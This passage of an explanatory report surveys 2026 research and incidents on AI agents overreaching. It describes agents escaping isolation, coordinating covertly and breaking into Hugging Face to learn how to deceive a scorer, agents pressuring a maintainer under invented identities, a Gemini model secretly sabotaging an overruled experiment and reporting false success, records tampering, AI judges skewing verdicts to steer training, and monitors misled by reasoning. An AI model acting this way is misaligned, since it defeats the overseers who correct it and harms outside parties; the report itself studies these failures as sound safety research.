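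- Training may have strengthened the habit by accident. If an agent happened to mine during an episode in which it also solved its task, the reward would have reinforced both.

The team did not report where the coins went. Knowing this would help, because an account that the agent had set up and returned to in later episodes would suggest a plan, while an account number copied from an online guide would suggest imitation.

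### The break-in at Hugging Face

Investigators know much more about an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must use to retrieve a secret piece of text called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but it meant to keep the agents off the internet. They reached it anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on Hugging Face's production systems, gained administrator-level access to part of them and downloaded four private code repositories.

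Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents had found a way to leave each other messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. The agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

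ExploitGym's creators estimate that in 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks, the agent can't break into the program using the weakness it is supposed to use. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that a scorer would check their records and fail any agent that had obtained the flag improperly, so they set out to deceive the scorer.

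The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked, hoping to find records of other ExploitGym runs there. Wijk and colleagues judged this a stronger motive than stealing answers, the explanation Fortune (2026) had given for the break-in in July. As far as the investigators could tell, the attack was also unnecessary, because OpenAI used no scorer that read the records and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had already calculated.

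### Seeking a score or seeking resources

The agents acquired much of what the argument about instrumentally useful resources predicts, including internet access, other people's login details, administrator rights and the labour of hundreds of other agents. But an agent that cared only about its score would also have gathered these if it thought they would help. The agents' behaviour when a resource stopped being useful, or when helping the group endangered their own runs, is more informative.

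One agent directed much of the work on the message board. It hoped that Hugging Face's servers were connected to the programs the agents had to break into. When the agents it sent to check found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. An agent that valued access for its own sake would have had good reason to continue, because the company's machines were still just as useful for other purposes.

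Some agents also tried experiments that could crash their programs or ruin their own scores, so that others could learn about the scorer. An agent trying to keep itself running, or one that cared only about its own score, would avoid this. Many of these agents thought they had little to lose, because they had already seen a flag they weren't supposed to have and expected to fail. But at least one had a large part of its budget left and worried about giving it up, and the others had to persuade it. These agents seem to have been working for the group's success against the scorer. One OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate in some situations, which may explain part of this.

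Events before July fit a general drive somewhat better. In May, an agent in training couldn't reach the files it needed for a spreadsheet task, so it tried to get onto the internet. Others began leaving notes asking for files. On June 26, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of a service that supplied software to OpenAI's test computers, and one created a lasting account there. They used this control until heavy traffic brought the service down on July 4. A lasting account can help with one long task, since some agents ran for days, but it can also help with tasks the agent has not yet been given.

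According to OpenAI, the research model behind most of the attack had trained while agents could use the notes and reach the internet. Training may therefore have rewarded agents for getting more access whenever they were stuck. Agents trained this way could keep seeking access even when it was no longer useful, as agents did with keys in the earlier experiment with keys and chests, but nobody has shown that this happened here.

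The agents were not doing what their owner wanted, whatever their motive. Their instructions limited them to the specified weakness, but the investigators found that agents joined the attack while recognising that it was out of scope and unethical. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

The evidence about motives comes mostly from the reasoning agents wrote down as they worked, which may not reveal everything that influenced them. The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse about 1,300 records. They found that it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they warn that their picture of the agents' reasoning may be too charitable. The scope they had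 agreed with OpenAI did not include how training had produced the behaviour.

### Ten runs out of 122

Later that month, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models, found agents overreaching in its cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents went beyond the test and took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations.

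| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

The share of runs is a better measure than the number of actions, because most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort. Even the runs were not fully independent, because, as Scientific American also reports, agents left behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse, which made further misconduct easier. The zero for the other five models is only limited reassurance, since a model that overreached in 6 per cent of runs would still have about a 7 per cent chance of showing no overreach in 44 runs.

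In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had arranged for the developers' cybersecurity filters to be switched off, so the agents did not have to break out of anything to do this.

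Some of these tasks were also faulty. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to think it could succeed only by going outside the task. But agents also overreached in some runs where they had enough information to solve the task properly, so faulty tasks explain only part of the behavior. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people, and AISI could not establish when the agents understood that the people were real.

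The agents did not try to break out of their test environment or attack AISI's own systems, which would have been an obvious source of extra computing power and access. This is some evidence against a general drive for resources, although agents that already had the open internet may have had little use for more. The accounts that remained after the runs are some evidence for such a drive. However, the agent that offered to collaborate addressed others working on the same challenge, so its offer may also have been a way to complete the task.

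The 8 per cent figure comes from difficult tasks with few restrictions, so we can't use it to predict how often an agent running a shop would do something similar.

### Whether reinforcement learning increases it

None of these incidents shows that reinforcement learning was responsible, because nobody has compared them with the behaviour of the same models before that training. "Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer" (He et al., 2025) examines whether language models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its test, InstrumentalEval, has 76 tasks in six groups, including shutdown avoidance, self-copying and hiding unwanted behaviour. The model being tested describes what it would do, and another model judges whether the answer contains the kind of instrumental reasoning that the task is meant to detect.

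Comparing finished models on such a test can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the models also differ in size, data and much else. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) avoids this problem by testing saved versions of one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, from different points in its training. The model's reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program could check, such as solutions to maths problems.

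| Stage of training | Tasks with instrumental reasoning, out of 76 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| After imitating example answers | 19 | 25.0% |
| After learning which of two answers people prefer | 29 | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
| End of reinforcement learning | 9 | 11.8% |

More than half of the early rise in the rate came before reinforcement learning began. The rate then peaked early in reinforcement learning and fell well below its starting level. In a larger model from the same family, it fell from 35.5 per cent after the first stage to 22.4 per cent at the end, with no measurements in between.

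This rise and fall is weak evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning steadily increases the pursuit of instrumental goals, because it seems to depend on one judge model alone. A second judge agreed with the first on 75 per cent of answers from the first stage and 88.2 per cent from the last, which are exactly the shares of answers that the first judge had cleared. The average difference between the two judges' scores also equals the first judge's average score at both stages. We would expect these matches if the second judge had given nearly every answer a score of zero.

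The experiment also cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. Models trained to reason often write more as training goes on, so later versions may have run out of space before reaching a plan that the judge could flag. Some of the questions also encourage objectionable answers. In one, the model is helping to organise a climate conference that influential sceptics plan to attend, and the prompt asks it to include steps that people may not immediately notice. A model that answers with a secret plan may just be following the prompt.

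Alparslan and colleagues point out that rewarding a model for correct answers in maths or coding gives it little direct reason to acquire resources. Training it on profit would give it much more reason to. Their result is therefore weak evidence about Christiano's automated company, whose reward depends on what it acquires.

### What agents do when a shortcut is available

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested actions instead of stated plans. They gave ten models seven realistic tasks on isolated computers. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, the agent had to keep cloud services running on a short budget. It could reduce the services and request more time, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, it could run a job through an account with more privileges than the one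 it was assigned.

Each model did each job three times in each of eight versions, making 1,680 runs. Agents took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1 per cent. The differences between versions are more informative than the average. The last two counts below were calculated from the reported percentages.

| Version of the job | Shortcuts taken in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 |
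| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |
| Shortcut allowed and useful for the task | 17 |
| Shortcut allowed but useless for the task | 1 |

Agents rarely broke the rules when they could finish the job properly, and they almost never took the shortcut when it didn't help with the job, even if they had permission. This is some of the best evidence against a general drive in these models. Telling the agent that success was critical made no difference. In 83 of the 86 cases, an audit supported the finding that the agent took the shortcut deliberately. In 74 of these, the agent had tried the official procedure first, and in 69 it had opened a document that stated the rule before acting. Ignorance of the rules therefore explains few of these cases.

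Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut, although both had engaged in price-fixing in Andon Labs' simulations, where they were told to do whatever it took. When the official procedure was blocked in the budget job, GPT-5.5 reported the remaining shortfall and left the task unfinished. A small follow-up with the Gemini models suggests that owners can discourage shortcuts. The models took one in 13 of 18 blocked runs, but in only 4 of 18 when the researchers gave them an approved way to report the problem. A reminder of the policy worked equally well.

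Another test, *SysAdmin* (2026), also found a low rate. A judge model flagged power-seeking, which included acquiring resources, in 1.82 per cent of cases. Human reviewers rejected 11 of 51 flagged cases. If the same proportion of all flagged cases were rejected, the rate would fall to about 1.4 per cent. To check that the method could detect power-seeking, the researchers told a model to seek extra privileges and resist being stopped, and the judge flagged all 40 of those runs. The judge can therefore catch blatant cases, but an agent quietly keeping more access than it needs is harder to recognise.

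Neither test compares a model before and after reinforcement learning, so they show how often trained agents overreach but not why. A low rate per run may also give little protection when agents can communicate. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July, and one agent's first message started the board that about 1,200 of them later used.

### Whether the agent stops

ROME is the only case here in which an agent clearly took resources with no apparent use for its task, and it has the fewest published details. In the other cases, agents mostly sought access because they were stuck on their tasks. The cases together support the modest claim that capable agents will take resources that seem useful, even against instructions, but they give little support to the claim that agents gather resources regardless of their task.

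Researchers would learn the most from watching what an agent does once more access can no longer improve its result. They could put the Hugging Face agents back into a copy of the July test, with a simulated outside world, and tell them truthfully that the flags they had calculated would earn full marks. If the agents handed in their flags and stopped, that would suggest they had overreached for the sake of the score. If they kept collecting login details and administrator rights, their behavior would be much harder to explain without some wider drive, or at least a habit that continues when it no longer serves its purpose.

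Researchers would also need to examine training to tell a drive from a habit. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models in similar situations, search the training data for earlier incidents and remove parts of that data to see whether the behaviour changes. If removing the episodes in which unauthorised access was rewarded also stopped the later break-ins, that would suggest the models had learned a specific habit in training, which developers could prevent.

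The tests so far also give agents little reason to save. In *Instrumental Choices*, the jobs are short and the agents have no long-running memory, so spare credits are worth little once the job ends. A better test would give an agent a series of unrelated jobs and one account that lasts through all of them. After each job, the agent could take someone else's credits before knowing what the next job was or whether credits would help. An agent that takes what it wasn't given only to complete its current task would leave those credits alone.

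Whether an agent has a drive for resources beyond its task would matter less for some owners. An agent taking a test is finished once it passes, but an agent told to raise a company's profit can always use more money or access. It could keep taking resources for as long as it ran, even if it had no drive beyond that task.

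## Whether training for owners' wishes keeps pace with training for results

Besides training agents to get results, developers ask people which of an agent's replies or actions are better, and train the agent to produce more of what people prefer. Owners could hand over more work each year without taking on more risk if this training improved as fast as training for results. If it improves more slowly, the gap between how well agents get results and how well they follow their owners' wishes will widen with each new agent.

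### Learning a reward from people's choices

A shop owner can't write a formula for a good reply to a complaint, but she can usually say which of two replies she prefers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback turns such choices into a reward:

1. A language model writes two replies to the same message, such as a complaint about a faulty kettle.
2. A person picks the better reply. Developers collect thousands of these choices, covering many kinds of message.
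3. The developers use the choices to train a reward model, which gives each reply a score.
4. The language model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to earn higher scores. Nobody has to read these replies.

The usual formula links the scores, written r̂, to the chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B:

$$\Pr(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat r(A)-\hat r(B))}}$$

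The predicted chance that a person picks A is 50 per cent if the scores are equal and 73 per cent if A scores one point higher. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions match people's choices as well as possible. Although the learned score is still a proxy, like the bank balance, it can reflect politeness, honesty and anything else people noticed when they chose, but not what they missed.

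If a reward model slightly overrates replies that sound confident, the error hardly matters at first. But training favours high scores, so it reinforces overrated replies as well as good ones. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out a simple case. If quality and error are independent, follow normal distributions and vary by the same amount, half of any gain in the score is a real gain in quality. Training then still improves quality, but by less than the score suggests. True quality falls only if something else goes wrong, for example if training leads the model to kinds of reply that nobody compared, where the reward model's scores are unreliable.

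### How far training can go before it does harm

Gao and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, measured when this happens. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then trained language models to score well on the smaller ones. With reinforcement learning, the true reward followed the formula

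$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D_KL, measures how far the trained policy π has moved from the starting policy π₀. It is zero if each reply is equally likely under both policies. If the trained policy always gives a reply that the starting policy gave one time in 20, the divergence is about 3 and d is about 1.7. The constant α sets how quickly the true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the reward model's errors later reduce it.

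With α = 1 and β = 0.5, true reward peaks at about 1.36 near d = 2.7 and returns to zero near d = 7.4. Beyond that point, the owner would have been better off with the starting policy. A policy would be at the peak if it always gave a reply that the starting policy gave one time in 1,600. The smaller reward model's score keeps rising past the peak, so an owner who watched only that score would see no reason to stop training.

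Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from the training than one with 1.2 billion, but true reward peaked at almost the same distance for both. This is some evidence against the idea that a more capable agent always exploits the same reward model more. But both language models are small by today's standards, and they wrote single replies instead of running a business.

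*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) later found a similar rise and fall in methods that train on people's choices without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. The same formula fitted the results well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the exact formula may not matter much.

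Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much more judgement data would help. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}},$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that developers allow. If they allow enough divergence, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the best gain by only about 41 per cent. The theory also implies that developers should increase K only as fast as log M. If they allow more, they risk training the model to exploit the reward model's errors.

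Experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons fitted this pattern closely, even when random noise had changed about a third of the choices. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well as its square root, so the evidence is stronger for sharply diminishing returns than for the exact formula. A large reward model again supplied the judgements, and Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the result with human judges or with policies trained by reinforcement learning. If it holds there, collecting more judgements of the same kind won't be enough for steering to keep pace with ability, and developers will also need better judgements or models that learn more from each one.

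### Cheating when a program does the checking

Developers also train today's agents on tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that passes a set of tests. This avoids the errors of a learned reward, but the checks can have loopholes. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current models routinely write the expected answers to tests into their code, train on test data and play down problems in their work.

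Researchers disagree about how far this kind of cheating spreads. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in coding environments that the company used to train its real models. Before training a model in these environments, they trained it on documents about ways to cheat. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the model became strongly and consistently misaligned outside the coding tasks as well.

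*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports a milder result from training with reinforcement learning alone. The model learned some ways to cheat and sometimes found new ones in unfamiliar environments, but it did not become more broadly misaligned. The documents may explain the difference, though the two experiments probably differed in other ways too. Whether an agent that has learned to fake a test result will also lie to its owner's suppliers so far seems to depend on what else it has learned.

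### Agents that want to score well

Redwood Research thinks much of this behaviour increasingly resembles "fitness-seeking", a motivation to do well in training and evaluations. A fitness-seeker might want a high reward for its current task, or want its developers to keep using it. Training could favour such goals because they are simple and lead to high scores on many tasks. Redwood expects much of the risk to come from agents that are partly fitness-seeking and otherwise well-meaning.

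Such an agent is easier to manage than one secretly planning to take power. Its owner can often satisfy it with few resources, it has little reason to protect other copies of itself, and it tends to cheat openly enough for people to notice. The agents that attacked Hugging Face to learn how a scorer worked fit much of this description, although a selfish fitness-seeker would not have risked its own score to help the others.

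In the near term, Redwood worries most about "Potemkin work", its term for work that looks good wherever somebody might check. A fitness-seeking shop agent asked for a ten-year plan would write whatever its owner was likely to approve. Developers can run experiments to see whether a change makes a model more capable, but research on safety or strategy is much harder to check. Fitness-seeking agents would therefore speed up work on capabilities more than work on steering.

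Redwood's analysis, which it calls speculative, also describes dangers that would come later. One copy of an agent might develop an ambitious goal during a long job and spread it to others through shared notes. An outsider might win an agent over by promising it reward. A very capable agent might conclude that taking control was the most reliable way to secure its reward.

Redwood proposes more concrete remedies. Developers could improve the quality of rewards near the end of training, because a fitness-seeker would need only a few examples to learn what now earned reward. They could also use "inoculation prompting", in which they explicitly tell a model to exploit loopholes during training. Cheating in training is then consistent with what the developers want, so the model is less likely to learn to cheat against their wishes.

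### Agents that overrule their owners

Some agents have failed their owners because they objected to the task. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put models from six developers into simulated workplaces to look for serious failures.

In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on an experiment to remove another model's internal representations of introspection. Gemini objected because it thought the other model would lose the ability to withdraw consent. After the project lead overruled it, Gemini replaced a file with one full of zeros, so the experiment ran normally but removed nothing. It reported that the run had succeeded, and admitted what it had done only when the lead asked directly.

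Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, secretly in 11 of them, and wrote in 12 runs that it might be in a test. Ten of the 12 models tested, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, interfered in at least five runs, but only one other model interfered secretly, in a single run.

In another scenario, a startup founder asked an agent to help him close his company. The company's files listed a $35,000 payment to him. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sent investors a figure that the company's lawyer had not approved, then removed the payment from a spreadsheet at the founder's request. GPT-5.5 tampered with company records in 13 of 20 runs, DeepSeek V4 in all 20, and two other models in none. In at least one run, GPT-5.5 instead used the founder's laptop to warn the investors, although he had told it to stop.

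These cases differ when judged by the standards set out earlier. If the founder is the owner, the agent that deleted the payment did what its owner wanted and harmed other people, while the agent that warned the investors defied its owner for a good reason. If the company is the owner, the verdicts may reverse, because the founder was hiding money taken from the company. The Gemini case is a clearer example of the gap, since the people running the project had considered Gemini's objection and overruled it. The case also shows that training an agent to care about right and wrong can make it harder to steer if the agent doesn't also learn to object openly or refuse.

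Twenty runs per model can show that a failure recurs but give only a rough estimate of how often. Gemini's 11 secret interventions in 20 runs are consistent with a true rate of about 34 to 74 per cent. Lynch and colleagues warn against using the results to rank models, because they developed the scenarios by repeatedly testing certain models, including Gemini.

### The release that OpenAI cancelled

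OpenAI found a clearer case of a model becoming more capable but harder to steer. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but announced in late September that it would not. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model sometimes went beyond its permitted tasks without checking back, and that it described its own actions less accurately than its predecessor had.

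Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before the work is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. A shop owner would face the same problem if she wanted an agent to keep trying when a supplier doesn't answer, but not to sign a contract she hasn't seen.

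OpenAI made these measurements itself, and the press reports give no failure rates, so outsiders can't tell how much worse the model was. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company will look for the cause, keep the underlying model for later versions and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. OpenAI therefore seems to expect further training to fix the problem. The decision to cancel the release also shows that, even in a competitive market, a developer will sometimes hold back a more capable agent because it can't steer the agent well enough.

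### AI agents that repair other models

The best recent evidence that steering can improve quickly comes from AI agents that do alignment research. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) described an agent that gave a model further training, which reduced failures such as flattering users. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to treat ten failures, including deception, power-seeking and reward hacking.

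For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and used it to train a small open model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five tests of the failure, and the agents shared their results before trying again. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or see the test questions.

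Chen and his co-authors measured how much of the distance to a perfect score each method closed. A method that raises a model's score from 0.6 to 0.9 out of 1, for example, closes 75 per cent of the distance. According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent, depending on the failure. All ten also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods the team selected for further checks worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

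The agents also beat proposals from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures they worked on. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the distance on average, and six researchers' proposals closed 20 per cent. The best human proposal, however, came much closer to the agents' best.

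The fixes may have made the models worse at following instructions, and a shop owner may not want a more honest agent if it ignores more of her instructions. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their check could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores for following precise instructions fell for all ten chosen methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop was small enough to be chance, but a drop in all ten suggests a real effect.

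In a test closer to real development, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect score. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72 per cent. So a weaker model can correct much of the misalignment that tests can measure in a stronger one.

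Chen and colleagues did not test whether the repairs would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. This is the most important gap in their evidence on this question, because a developer might make an agent honest and then train it for months to earn money. They also caught the agents cheating in 2.4 per cent of attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method to get a higher score by chance, but none of those attempts became a reported result.

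### Judging work that owners can't check

The automated researchers could test whether a method worked, but an owner often has no such test. AI-assisted judging is meant to help an owner who can't check an agent's work herself. An AI judge reads everything the agent did, looks for errors and cheating, and either reports to the owner or rewards the agent based on its verdict. In debate, two AI systems point out flaws in each other's answers. Both methods rely on faults being easier for people to confirm than to find.

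The problem gets harder once agents are more capable than the people supervising them. Researchers can study this now by having a weak model stand in for the human supervisor and using its judgements to train a stronger model. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built AI agents that looked for better ways to do this, and the agents outperformed human researchers. The work is promising because it addresses supervision itself. However, the researchers need a way to score each method, and an owner whose agent does work she can't understand may not have one.

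*Can we safely automate alignment research* distinguishes evaluating an agent's output from evaluating the process that produced it. Both can fail if the judge has aims of its own. Lynch and colleagues gave AI judges 18 records in which a Claude model had refused an instruction, such as to help run a surveillance system, and asked whether the model had followed its instructions. The correct answer was always no. In one version, the judges learned that developers would use a "no" to train future models not to refuse.

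| Judge | Wrong when "no" would discourage refusing | Wrong when "yes" would discourage refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 3.3% |

The records were the same in both columns, so the judges were changing their answers to influence the training. Some said so in their reasoning. Judges from other developers were wrong in about 1 to 14 per cent of cases when "no" would discourage refusing, but the researchers had picked records involving values that Claude models are especially likely to defend. A stricter definition of following instructions helped a lot. Under it, Opus 4.8 answered correctly 92 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview was wrong in only 6.7 per cent of cases but mostly avoided answering.

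A fitness-seeking judge might be more reliable here, because it would have little reason to protect the model it was judging. Redwood Research therefore considers it promising to have one copy of a fitness-seeking model monitor another. But the monitor might not report cheating if it expected people to miss the cheating too.

AI monitors also have a mixed record on real incidents. Anthropic checked whether its newer monitors would have caught three cases in which Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during tests that were supposed to be offline. Its live blocking monitors caught this kind of behaviour reliably. But monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards can be misled by it, and they would have missed the worst case because the model, Claude Mythos 5, had written so persuasively that its surroundings were simulated.

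Even when monitoring works, someone has to act on its alerts. In September, an OpenAI agent in training reached a public chatbot although it was supposed to be offline. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run stopped only about two and a half hours later.

### Whether steering is falling behind

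Comparisons of successive models give mixed results. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports AISI's tests of three OpenAI models on simulated cybersecurity tasks. GPT-5.5 never completed an attack on targets outside its task, though it took fewer tests. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent of runs, and GPT-6 Astra, the released model before GPT-6.1 Astra, in 29.2 per cent. The increase could reflect worse steering or greater skill, since an older model that tried such an attack and failed would look well-behaved. GPT-6 Astra had also earned the most in Andon Labs' vending test without lying, so a good record in one kind of work is weak evidence about another.

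Anthropic's models have improved on a similar measure. Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic also found that its models had become less likely over time to explain away evidence that their actions had real effects, and that more alignment training reduced this tendency further. However, Mythos 5 had behaved unusually badly, so some improvement on it was likely anyway. The newer models also took the harmful action only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated.

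The summer case studies show no steady trend across four versions of Claude Opus, listed here from oldest to newest.

| Version | Interfered with the experiment | Tampered with company records | Leaked confidential information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 8 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Opus 4.6 | 13 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Opus 4.7 | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Opus 4.8 | 5 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

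Developers' own risk ratings are more reassuring. In early 2026, for example, Anthropic judged in its risk report on Opus 4.6 that the risk of the model causing a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. Such a rating can be right even if a model often exceeds its instructions, because most overreach is far from catastrophic. But Anthropic concedes that its testing before release did not reveal misalignment as severe as it later found in the break-ins. Models may also behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. Lynch and colleagues cite an experiment in which a Claude model's rate of blackmail in a simulated office rose from zero to about 7 per cent when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test.

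To find out whether steering lags, researchers would have to measure both how many jobs an agent completes and how many of those it does in ways its owner would endorse. Suppose an older agent completes 40 jobs out of 100, and its owner would endorse how it did 36 of them. A newer agent completes 80 of the same jobs, and she would endorse how it did 64. She gets far more useful work from the newer agent, but the number of jobs done in ways she would reject has risen from 4 to 16, and their share of completed jobs has doubled from 10 to 20 per cent. Steering would appear to improve if the developer reported only the number of endorsed jobs, but to worsen if it reported only the share she would reject.

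Some of the jobs should be impossible to finish without breaking a rule, since agents overreach most when they are stuck. Otherwise a newer agent might look better behaved only because it found the old jobs easy. Researchers should also count failed attempts to break the rules, keep the jobs secret from developers, and add harder jobs as agents improve. They would need about 430 runs per model, compared with the 20 in the summer case studies, to reliably distinguish a 5 per cent rate of overreach from one of 10 per cent.

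Chen and colleagues warn that some failures may appear only during work that lasts for days. Each measurement of such a failure could then require many long runs, while developers could still measure many abilities with quick tests. Developers would have to wait longer to learn whether each fix had worked, so the researchers worry that alignment may progress more slowly than ability, though they do not expect it to stop progressing.
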